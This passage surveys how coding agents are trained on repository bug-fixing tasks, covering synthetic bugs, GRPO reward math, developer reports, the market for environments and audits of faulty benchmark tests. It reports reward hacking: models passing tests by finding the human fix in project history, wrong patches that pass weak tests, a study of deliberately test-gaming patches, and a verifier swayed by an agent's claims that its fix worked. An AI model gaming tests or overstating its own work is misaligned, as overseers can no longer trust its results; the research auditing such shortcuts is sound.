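Jain and colleagues' better-known figure, 51 percent, comes from making 26 attempts at each task and choosing one. They tried two ways of choosing. In the first, a model trained to write tests produces a set for each issue, and they choose the attempt that passes the most of these tests without breaking existing behaviour. The second uses a verifier model like SWE-Gym's.

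| Method of choosing | Attempts per task | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 34.4% |
| Generated tests | 26 | 43.7% |
| Verifier model | 26 | 42.8% |
| Both together | 26 | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 26 | 64.4% |

The two methods fail in different ways. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could separate the best correct patch from the best wrong one, so many attempts tied. Occasionally a test even passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. The verifier gives finer scores but relies too heavily on what the agent writes about its own work. In one failed attempt that the verifier accepted, it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

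The combined method first keeps only the attempts that the verifier ranks highest. For each of these, it calculates

s = (number of generated tests passed) + (verifier's score between 0 and 1).

The tests therefore decide first, and the verifier breaks ties. The 51 percent measures this whole system, so it is weak evidence about the training tasks alone. The right figure to compare with SWE-smith's 40.2 percent is 34.4 percent.

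### Bugs that agents make by accident

SWE-smith's weak results with deliberately planted bugs suggested looking for unintended ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to invent a new feature for each of SWE-smith's 128 projects and add it without breaking anything. Whenever the new code broke an existing test, they had a bug. If all the tests passed, they asked the model to keep changing the code until one failed.

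These bugs were hard to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 41.4 percent of them, compared with 54.6 percent of the bugs that Sonwane and colleagues explicitly requested and 65.9 percent of SWE-smith's.

To see which bugs were better for training, they first trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 5,600 trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. It scored 49.9 percent on Verified. They then added 1,200 trajectories of one kind at a time. Accidental bugs raised the score to 51.9 percent, more R2E-Gym tasks to 50.7 and more SWE-smith tasks to 50.5, while deliberate bugs did not raise it. These are averages over three runs, but the differences are small. In a model with 14 billion weights, adding the accidental bugs by the same method lowered the score from 41.1 to 40.4 percent.

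The larger model scored 54.6 percent when trained on all the data combined. Sonwane and colleagues expect the method to become less effective as models improve, because a model that adds features without breaking anything produces no bugs. They suggest having the model being trained generate the bugs itself.

### A model that sets its own tasks

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a single model that alternates between inserting bugs and repairing them, and improves at both through reinforcement learning. The model starts with only a container in which a project is installed, and has to work out how to run the tests.

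To insert a bug, the model writes one patch that breaks the code and a second that removes or weakens the tests that would expose the fault. This imitates a real bug that a project's tests failed to catch. To repair the bug, the model receives the broken code and the missing tests instead of an issue description. The system deletes the Git history first so the model cannot look up the original code.

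Automatic checks reject bugs that do not work as described. One check restores the files in the bug patch one at a time and requires at least one failing test to pass again each time. This prevents the model from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. If a repair fails, the half-repaired code can become a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug.

The model earns +1 for a repair that passes all tests and −1 otherwise. The reward for inserting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

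- r = −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

The reward is about 0.78 for a bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts and 0.1 for one that it repairs half the time. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that are very hard, but not impossible, to repair.

A simpler reward that only checked whether the bug was valid worked almost as well as this formula. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model can't learn enough about what makes a bug difficult from a single noisy number. Their instructions to the model had more effect than the choice of reward. When they simply asked for bugs, the model ended up making trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history.

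Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter Meta coding model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its resolve rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the same containers, with human-written issues and the usual tests, gave lower scores throughout training. Training only on repairing bugs saved from earlier self-play also gave lower scores, which suggests that continuing to generate new bugs helps. The method still needs real projects with working installations.

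### Whether synthetic bugs resemble real ones

A typical bug in SWE-bench passed the project's own tests and was found later by a user. A bug in SWE-smith breaks an existing test, so the project's maintainers would normally have caught it before merging the code. The two sets of bugs therefore affect different parts of a program. In Flask, SWE-bench's tasks break 7 percent of the tests that come with them, while SWE-smith's break 89 percent. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage because training covers more of the code, but the bugs are therefore not a sample of those that occur in practice.

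Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort bugs by type. SWE-smith's bugs were concentrated in faulty logic and conditions, while real bugs and the accidental bugs in BugPilot were spread more evenly over many types. In size, however, SWE-smith's bugs are closer to real ones. They and the patches in SWE-bench Verified both affect 1.2 files on average and barely change the length of the code. BugPilot's bugs affect 4.2 files and add 416 lines, because each includes a whole new feature. In principle, a model could pass the tests by deleting the feature, since the original code passed them without it.

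The SWE-bench team released 1,000 tasks made from real pull requests alongside its synthetic JavaScript bugs, because real pull requests include changes across several files that automatic edits cannot always imitate.

The evidence for synthetic tasks comes mostly from training results. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from real GitHub issues and another on 400 from tasks with generated issues and tests, and the models scored 28.0 and 27.8 percent. Both sets used real code changes, so the result supports synthetic descriptions and tests more than synthetic bugs. Larger sets of real issues have not clearly done better. Guo, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,809 real tasks from SWE-Factory, which they built, and raised its score on Verified from 5.8 to 21.0 percent. A Qwen model of the same size trained on R2E-Gym reached 26.8 percent,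 though with a different set-up.

Meta's experiment is stronger evidence that training tasks need not resemble real ones. During self-play, the model saw only code and tests, never an issue written in ordinary language, and many of its bugs were made by deleting large sections of code. It still got better at resolving real GitHub issues, and it improved more than the model trained on human-written issues.

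## Reinforcement learning on repository tasks and its adoption by model developers

SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym mostly trained models to imitate successful attempts and discarded the failures. Reinforcement learning also learns from failures, by making the actions in them less likely. It requires far more attempts than imitation, and therefore far more running containers, but it does not need a stronger model to copy. By 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and other developers had described collections of ten thousand to several hundred thousand repository tasks for training their own models.

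### One training step

Most of these projects use some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the language model.)

Each training step starts with a batch of tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study that used SWE-Gym, each batch had 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 128 attempts. In each attempt, the model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it submits a patch or reaches a limit (80 tool calls in that study). The system then runs the hidden tests and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

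GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the others at the same task. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula. If r₁ to r_G are the rewards of the G attempts in a group, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread.

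Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix the calendar bug described earlier, and two pass. Then μ = 2/8 = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
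| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Finally, the system adjusts the model's weights so that everything the model wrote in an attempt becomes more probable if the attempt's advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative. A cap on the size of these changes keeps training stable. The update excludes the output of commands because the model did not write it.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the numerator and σ are both zero. Implementations therefore add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from eight attempts that took as much compute as any others.

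*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by σ also gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves, because σ is small for them. Several coding projects therefore skip this division. For its agent training, *GLM-5* describes subtracting only the group average, which in the example would give +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure.

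### Why developers filter tasks by pass rate

If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, the chance that a group of eight contains both a pass and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The chance of a mixed group is about 15 percent for a task with a 2 percent pass rate, 90 percent at a 25 percent pass rate, and 34 percent at a 95 percent pass rate. Very hard and very easy tasks therefore waste most of the computing time spent on them. Larger groups help with the hard tasks. With 64 attempts per group, the chance at a 2 percent pass rate rises to 73 percent, so developers can use tasks that a model solves only once in 64 or 128 tries.

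In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured pass rates on four public training sets before training on them. They had two strong open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt each task between three and twelve times. The models solved most tasks either every time or never, and the researchers kept only the tasks with mixed results.

| Training set | Tasks attempted | Solved at least once |
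|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 44% |
| SWE-smith | 14,103 | 45% |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 65% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 71% |

As a model's pass rates rise during training, the right selection of tasks changes. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a good set has a smooth range of difficulty. Another interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model never solves at first, since it may solve them later, and dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent. At that rate, a group of eight attempts still includes both passes and failures 94 percent of the time, so the reason for dropping the task is probably that harder ones teach more. A pass rate of zero can also mean that a task is impossible, and one founder wanted a person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer before anyone trained on them.

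### Rewarding similarity to the human patch

Meta's SWE-RL, from February 2025, used public data from open-source projects, including past versions of their code, issues and pull requests. The model wrote a change to resolve an issue, and a simple program scored the change by how closely its text resembled the gold patch, so training did not involve running any of the projects' code.

This reward needs no installation, so any merged pull request can become a training task, including the great majority that automatic installers cannot get to run. It also gives partial credit. If four patches have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, so the model learns something even if none would pass the tests.

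But patches with similar text can behave differently. The patch that scored 0.9 might copy the human fix but reverse one comparison, making it useless, while the patch that scored 0.4 might fix the bug correctly in a different way. Training would then push the model toward the broken patch. SWE-Llama's patch for the requests library would also have scored lower under a similarity reward, because it differed from the human programmer's patch, even though it passed every test.

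Even so, the method worked well. Meta used it to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which resolved 41.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Resemblance to human patches must therefore be a reasonable guide to correctness on average, though it is wrong in many cases.

### Rewarding patches that pass the tests

*DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the research group Agentica, trained Alibaba's open reasoning model Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone, using no examples from a stronger model. The tests served as the reward. Training used about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, none of them from projects in SWE-bench Verified. The model could run commands, search, edit files and submit its solution.

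An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench's evaluation allows 30 minutes, but waiting that long for slow tests would have held up training. Each training step used 64 tasks, with eight attempts per task. After 200 steps, or roughly 100,000 attempts, the model's resolve rate on Verified had risen from 23 to 42.2 percent with one attempt per task. Training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

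DeepSWE solved 59 percent of the tasks when R2E-Gym's combination of generated tests and a verifier model selected one of 16 attempts per task. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 71 percent of the tasks. The single-attempt score is a better measure of what training achieved. On that score, DeepSWE was slightly ahead of the SWE-smith model, at 40.2 percent, but behind Devstral-Small, another open model, at 46.6 percent.

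Together AI also noticed habits that nobody had explicitly rewarded. The model began to think through unusual inputs after fixing a bug, and to look for existing tests that its change might break. It wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when working out a fix, but only 100 to 200 before a simple step such as running a script. These observations come from selected examples, so they don't show how common the habits were.

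The choice of training set mattered a lot. The team also tried SWE-smith and SWE-Gym but saw little improvement, because too often all eight attempts at a task failed. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues later found that these two sets had the largest shares of tasks that even stronger models never solved.

SWE-RL scored 41.0 percent and DeepSWE scored 42.2 percent, but these results are weak evidence of which reward is better because the projects used different base models, scaffolds and data. Still, the developers whose reports appear below all built environments that run code. Meta also used tests as the reward in its later self-play experiment.

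### Long attempts with one reward at the end

On a math problem, a model writes one answer and receives one score. A repository task can take a hundred or more actions, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If an attempt passes, the actions spent searching the wrong folder get as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. If it fails, training discourages the model from finding the right file as much as from editing it badly.

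Song and colleagues found that early in training, about 20 percent of attempts ran out of time without submitting anything, often because the model kept rewriting its own tests. These attempts all earned a reward of 0, but 24.3 percent of them had already produced code that resolved the issue. About one attempt in twenty was therefore correct but counted as a failure, and the average reward fell until training collapsed.

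SWE-Master submitted the code automatically when an attempt reached a limit. If the code passed, the model received half the reward it would have earned by ending the attempt itself. The system also told the model after every action how many it had left. Together AI had instead ignored every attempt that reached a limit, whether or not its code worked. It argued that a model may stumble on a correct patch early and then edit other files at random, and that a reward would reinforce the random edits too.

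Song and colleagues started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith. Training it to imitate successful attempts by MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2 to 57.8 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4 percent. In a 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning added 5.8 points. Imitation therefore produced most of the improvement, at least where stronger models were available to copy. Together AI had found no improvement after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on models that had first imitated Claude, so it is unclear how well the two methods combine.

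Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, instead gave separate credit to individual actions. The test results contain more information than the final 0 or 1, because they show which tests a patch has fixed and which it has broken. SWE-MILE runs the tests after every action that changes the code and keeps a running progress score,

Φ = 0.05 N + 0.2 V.

N measures whether the model has found the relevant files, usually those that the gold patch edits. A file counts 0.2 once its name appears in search results and 1 once the model has read it, and N is the average over these files. V measures progress on the tests:

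V = p − 0.1 (if any test has broken) − 0.5 b,

where p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. Each action earns the change in Φ that it causes.

Suppose a task has one relevant file, two fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests:

| Action | N | V | Φ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 |
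| The model opens the file | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | +0.040 |
| An edit fixes one test and breaks another | 1 | 0.39 | 0.128 | +0.078 |
| A second edit makes all the tests pass | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | +0.122 |

Opening the file a second time earns no credit, and breaking a test to repair it later earns no net credit. The system also passes a small part of each credit back to earlier actions, because a good edit usually depends on a good search. It then adds the credits to the attempt's ordinary advantage, which lies between −1 and 1, so the final result still counts for more than the intermediate steps.

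Cui and colleagues trained one model in several ways on 1,952 Python tasks from SWE-rebench V2. One rival method they tested, from *SWE-TRACE* (2026), combines the test result with scores on a list of criteria written for each task.

| Training method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
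| *SWE-TRACE* | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

GRPO improved the model and reduced the total text it wrote, but each attempt took over 40 percent more turns. SWE-MILE kept the number of turns about the same and cut the text by nearly half. Without the credits for individual steps, the same set-up scored 59.4 percent on Verified, so those credits account for more than four points. The test results contributed more than the file searches. The comparison is weakened because Cui and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and had more reason to tune their own.

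### Running thousands of containers

Repository tasks are also hard to run in large numbers. DeepSWE ran 512 containers at once, and these, together with containers from parallel experiments, eventually crashed Docker, the program that manages them. The team had to spread the work over a cluster of machines, each with about 200 processor cores and more than 6 terabytes of fast storage.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed the containers, because most Python projects need only the right packages, not their own copy of an operating system. It gives each attempt a private folder and uses standard Linux features to hide the rest of the machine from it. The packages for a typical task take about 100 megabytes, and the system stores them compressed and unpacks them when an attempt starts.

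This reduced storage from 295 to 13.5 gigabytes for SWE-smith, and from 605 to 89 gigabytes for SWE-bench Verified, where fewer tasks can share an installation. Preparing an environment took about 24 seconds instead of 90. Training worked about as well as with containers. A 7-billion-parameter model that SWE-smith's builders had already trained improved from 13.4 to 16.8 percent on Verified without containers, and to 16.4 percent with them.

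Yuan and colleagues' method uses fewer resources per attempt but covers fewer tasks. They kept only the SWE-smith tasks that worked with the standard installation commands, about 20,000 of 50,000, and they recommend ordinary containers for software that needs special system settings. The model still gets a single reward at the end of each attempt.

Attempts also differ greatly in length, and expensive processors sit idle if training waits for the slowest one in each batch. *GLM-5* describes Zhipu's solution, in which some machines generate attempts continuously while others update the model. A long attempt may therefore span more than one version of the model, and the system discards it if the oldest version is too far out of date. It also discards attempts whose container crashed, since scoring them 0 would penalize the model for a hardware fault. The system can run more than 1,000 attempts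 at once.

The smallest useful experiments now require fairly little compute. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that each main training run of a 9-billion-parameter model used between 168 and 401 GPU-hours on a single eight-GPU machine, compared with about 9,200 GPU-hours for DeepSWE's run.

### What model developers report

Companies' own technical reports are the clearest evidence that they adopted SWE-bench's format. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks among about 85,000 used to train the model as an agent. To build the coding tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of paired GitHub issues and pull requests, then used an agent running on its own model to install the projects and run their tests.

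*GLM-5* describes Zhipu's 10,000 environments in nine languages, which come from thousands of repositories. Their tasks include adding features and reorganising code as well as fixing bugs. Zhipu's system extracts fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for each environment, the two categories that Jimenez and colleagues defined in 2023. It also adds requirements to the task description where needed, so that a reasonable solution will pass the tests.

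Alibaba's Qwen team has reported the largest numbers. For *SWE-Universe*, it started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, filtered them to about one million, and ended with 807,693 environments. Of these, 717,122 have a linked issue, and the rest use the pull request's own title and description as the task. The team used the environments for reinforcement learning and for an earlier stage of training. It also applied the method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which resolved 75.3 percent of SWE-bench Verified. That model also trained on much else, so the score does not measure what the environments contributed.

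The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate set of nearly the same size, about 800,000 tasks. The Qwen team made these by inserting bugs into projects from SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and other public datasets, then checked the bugs against existing tests, much as SWE-smith does. A commercial developer was using academic training sets to build its own within about a year.

The same report shows that training on attempts made in one scaffold improved the model steadily in that scaffold but much less in others. A model trained in OpenHands did poorly in SWE-agent, while one trained in SWE-agent did moderately well in OpenHands. Part of what a model learns from repository tasks is therefore how to use particular tools, as the SWE-Gym results had already suggested.

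Some developers use the public formats directly. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a model from the American company Prime Intellect, describes training software that accepts tasks in the formats of R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-bench, a version of SWE-bench for several programming languages. The company's system stores more than 20,000 container images with repositories already installed.

| Report | Year | What the developer counts | Languages |
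|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | 24,667 tasks from real issues | At least 8 |
| *INTELLECT-3* | 2025 | Over 20,000 repository images | Not given |
| *GLM-5* | 2026 | Over 10,000 environments from real issues | 9 |
| *SWE-Universe* | 2026 | 807,693 environments from pull requests | At least 8 |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | 2026 | About 800,000 tasks with inserted bugs | More than 9 |

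These figures are not directly comparable because they count different things (images, environments and tasks), and a developer may train on only a fraction of what it has built after filtering by pass rate. A larger collection is also not necessarily better. The Qwen team found vague descriptions and mismatched tests in its data, and the model it trained to detect such problems was right 79 percent of the time.

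Later reports describe much the same method. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks made from real pull requests and commits, each with a gold patch and a test patch, and states that the original issue texts are too unreliable to use unedited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes agents that turn repository changes into runnable tasks, partly using SWE-Universe's method, and other agents that check the results.

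Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose far less, although their models lead most rankings. They do not appear to have published how many repository tasks they train on, where the tasks come from, or how much the tasks contribute to their models' coding ability. Song and colleagues complain that the secrecy around leading systems hides basic problems in building training data and choosing rewards, and they released their own code in response. The public evidence is indirect. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That sum covered environments of every kind, and Anthropic may not have spent it. Anthropic has also advertised jobs building environments.

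The Qwen team notes in *SWE-Universe* that companies, including DeepSeek, had reported collections of tens or hundreds of thousands of tasks without explaining in detail how they built them.

### The market for coding environments

Developers also buy environments. Barber and Denain list sellers including specialised startups and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-written examples and ratings. One founder said that AI companies were doing more of the work themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training plans private.

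An employee of one startup estimated that customers asked for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. This is one person's impression of one company's orders, but it is plausible that demand for environments is higher. A developer needs only a few good tests to measure a model, while training requires new tasks as the model masters the old ones.

Several interviewees put the price at roughly $200 to $2,000 per task, rising to $20,000 only rarely, for very complex software work. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. SWE-smith produced tasks for about 3 cents each. Buyers presumably pay thousands of times more for what automatic methods do badly, such as choosing the right difficulty and building graders that a model cannot trick. The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking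 as the most important sign of quality.

Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, and argues that saving money on the task itself would therefore be a false economy. DeepSWE used about two processor-hours per task, or perhaps $6 at an assumed $3 an hour. The largest companies certainly spend more, because they train bigger models with more and longer attempts, but the $2,400 estimate comes from a company that sells expensive tasks and benefits from the argument.

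Barber and Denain also found that demand was moving beyond SWE-bench-style tasks. One founder described a shift from simple fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass grading toward simulations of a programmer's whole working day, with GitHub, a task tracker and a code editor. Others expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. A researcher pointed out that some patches are much better designed than others that pass the same unit tests, a difference that a reward of 0 or 1 cannot capture.

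Cui and colleagues also trained a model to write whole repositories from scratch, using 3,675 tasks that typically start from an empty folder and have hundreds or thousands of tests. They rewarded each additional test that passed rather than the percentage passed, because one test among a thousand would hardly change the percentage. The model's score on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 25.7 to 33.1 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for ordinary GRPO.

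## Faulty tests and shortcuts

Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, but SWE-bench uses them to grade any change a model makes. Some of these tests reject correct fixes, and others accept wrong ones. These errors make benchmark scores too low or too high, and in reinforcement learning they also affect what the model learns. Some models have passed without solving the problem themselves, for instance by finding the human fix in the project's history.

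### Why a project's own tests grade badly

A programmer who writes a test for a pull request has usually already written the fix. The test confirms that this fix works and keeps the fault from coming back, so it can reasonably call a new function by whatever name the programmer chose. It does not have to work with someone else's fix. It also does not have to catch every wrong fix, because reviewers read the code before merging it.

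The issue is often incomplete too. OpenAI points out that contributors and maintainers settle many details in long exchanges, so the issue, the merged code and the tests do not always match. Because SWE-bench leaves out later comments, a model may receive only the start of a discussion, while the tests reflect what the contributors eventually decided.

SWE-bench's automatic filter can't detect either kind of fault, because it never tries any patch except the gold patch.

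### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation detail that a correct fix did not need. In 18.8 percent, they were too wide and checked for behaviour the issue did not specify. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

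These rates apply only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected. Even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4 percent of Verified. All 82 had passed the 2024 review, which was meant to remove such faults. The new audit began with tasks that a strong model kept failing, which probably made the faults easier to find.

The task pylint-4551 contains a typical narrow test. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue saying that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code stating what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model gives its function a different name, Python stops with an import error before running any test in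 that file, and the patch scores 0 even if the diagrams are correct.

The tests for Sympy-18199 are too wide. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. The issue gives the example a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The human pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when p is not prime. SWE-bench's problem statement covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

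Training sets built the same way have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes an audit of SWE-Gym in which two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If a check looked unfair, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch on that point, and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 (55 percent) of the 2,001 tasks they judged, the tests rejected a fix the models considered reasonable.

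This figure may be somewhat too high. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks without knowing the models' verdicts, and both judged that the issue and the code left the required detail open in only 33 of them. The researchers also tested the verdicts by adding the missing requirement to the issue. A model with 9 billion weights then passed, on average, about two more of its eight attempts at each repaired task. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

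Faulty tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74 percent of those the model never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. A task that no attempt solves is therefore more likely to have faulty tests than to be just difficult.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which humans had reviewed differently. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, an engineer clarified each task's description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the task was solvable. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too.

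An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each project, ran its tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set, and the engineers classified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent.

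OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the task does not specify. OpenAI had previously called these narrow tests.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer. These correspond to the earlier category of wide tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
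- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews differed most on low coverage. Engineers chose this label most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agent-assisted review. Both reviews included only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presented a repaired set of 642 tasks. Twenty-three engineers had spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults. They checked each repair by having someone who had not seen the original solution write a new one.

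Some weak tests remained in the repaired set. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the task, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from that set. In some attempts, the model could read the hidden tests, which an ordinary coding agent cannot do. The result therefore measures whether such patches can pass the tests, not how often agents submit them.

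### Wrong fixes that pass

Weak tests are harder to notice than unfair ones because nobody has an obvious reason to re-examine a patch that passed. In 2024, researchers found some weak tests by manually comparing an early agent's successful patches with the human fixes. Later studies used language models to write additional tests.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for tests on which a model's patch and the gold patch gave different results. One example comes from seaborn, a charting library, where the task was to fit a curve through data points even when some values were missing. The project's test had missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test but failed when only x had missing values.

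Yu and colleagues found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for these tasks were wrong. Faults in the evaluation program also caused 79 wrong patches to pass on Verified. The program reads test results from printed text, and it could read a comment as the name of a test when a result ran over two lines.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something elsewhere in the project. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. About 7.8 percent failed a test that the gold patch passed.

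Wang and colleagues then generated new tests and found that 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently from the gold patch. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide whether the other 51 were correct. Overall, they estimated that wrong patches had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

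One of the wrong patches was for sympy, which is supposed to raise an error if someone creates a point with imaginary coordinates. When automatic evaluation was off, sympy raised this error for ordinary points too. The human programmer corrected the check, whereas the agent's patch skipped it in that mode. This fixed the reported problem but let imaginary coordinates through, and no test in the benchmark used any.

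In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported a higher rate. They had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8 percent. The top agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent on Verified and dropped to fifth place.

Some of those rejections are debatable. In a Django task about passing a database password to another program, the new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. The gold patch converts it to text, but 25 agents' patches do not, so they fail. The issue does not ask for this conversion, so the new test arguably has the same fault as the tests in sympy-18199.

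A stricter test can thus replace one kind of error with the other. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended too closely on the gold patch. Some model-written tests are wrong. In one of Rajan's experiments, 65 of 105 tests meant to catch bad patches failed on the gold patch.

Weak tests are also common in training sets. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and another collection, all of which had passed the usual check with the gold patch. In 5,351 (30 percent), the tests gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch that a model had written from the issue alone.

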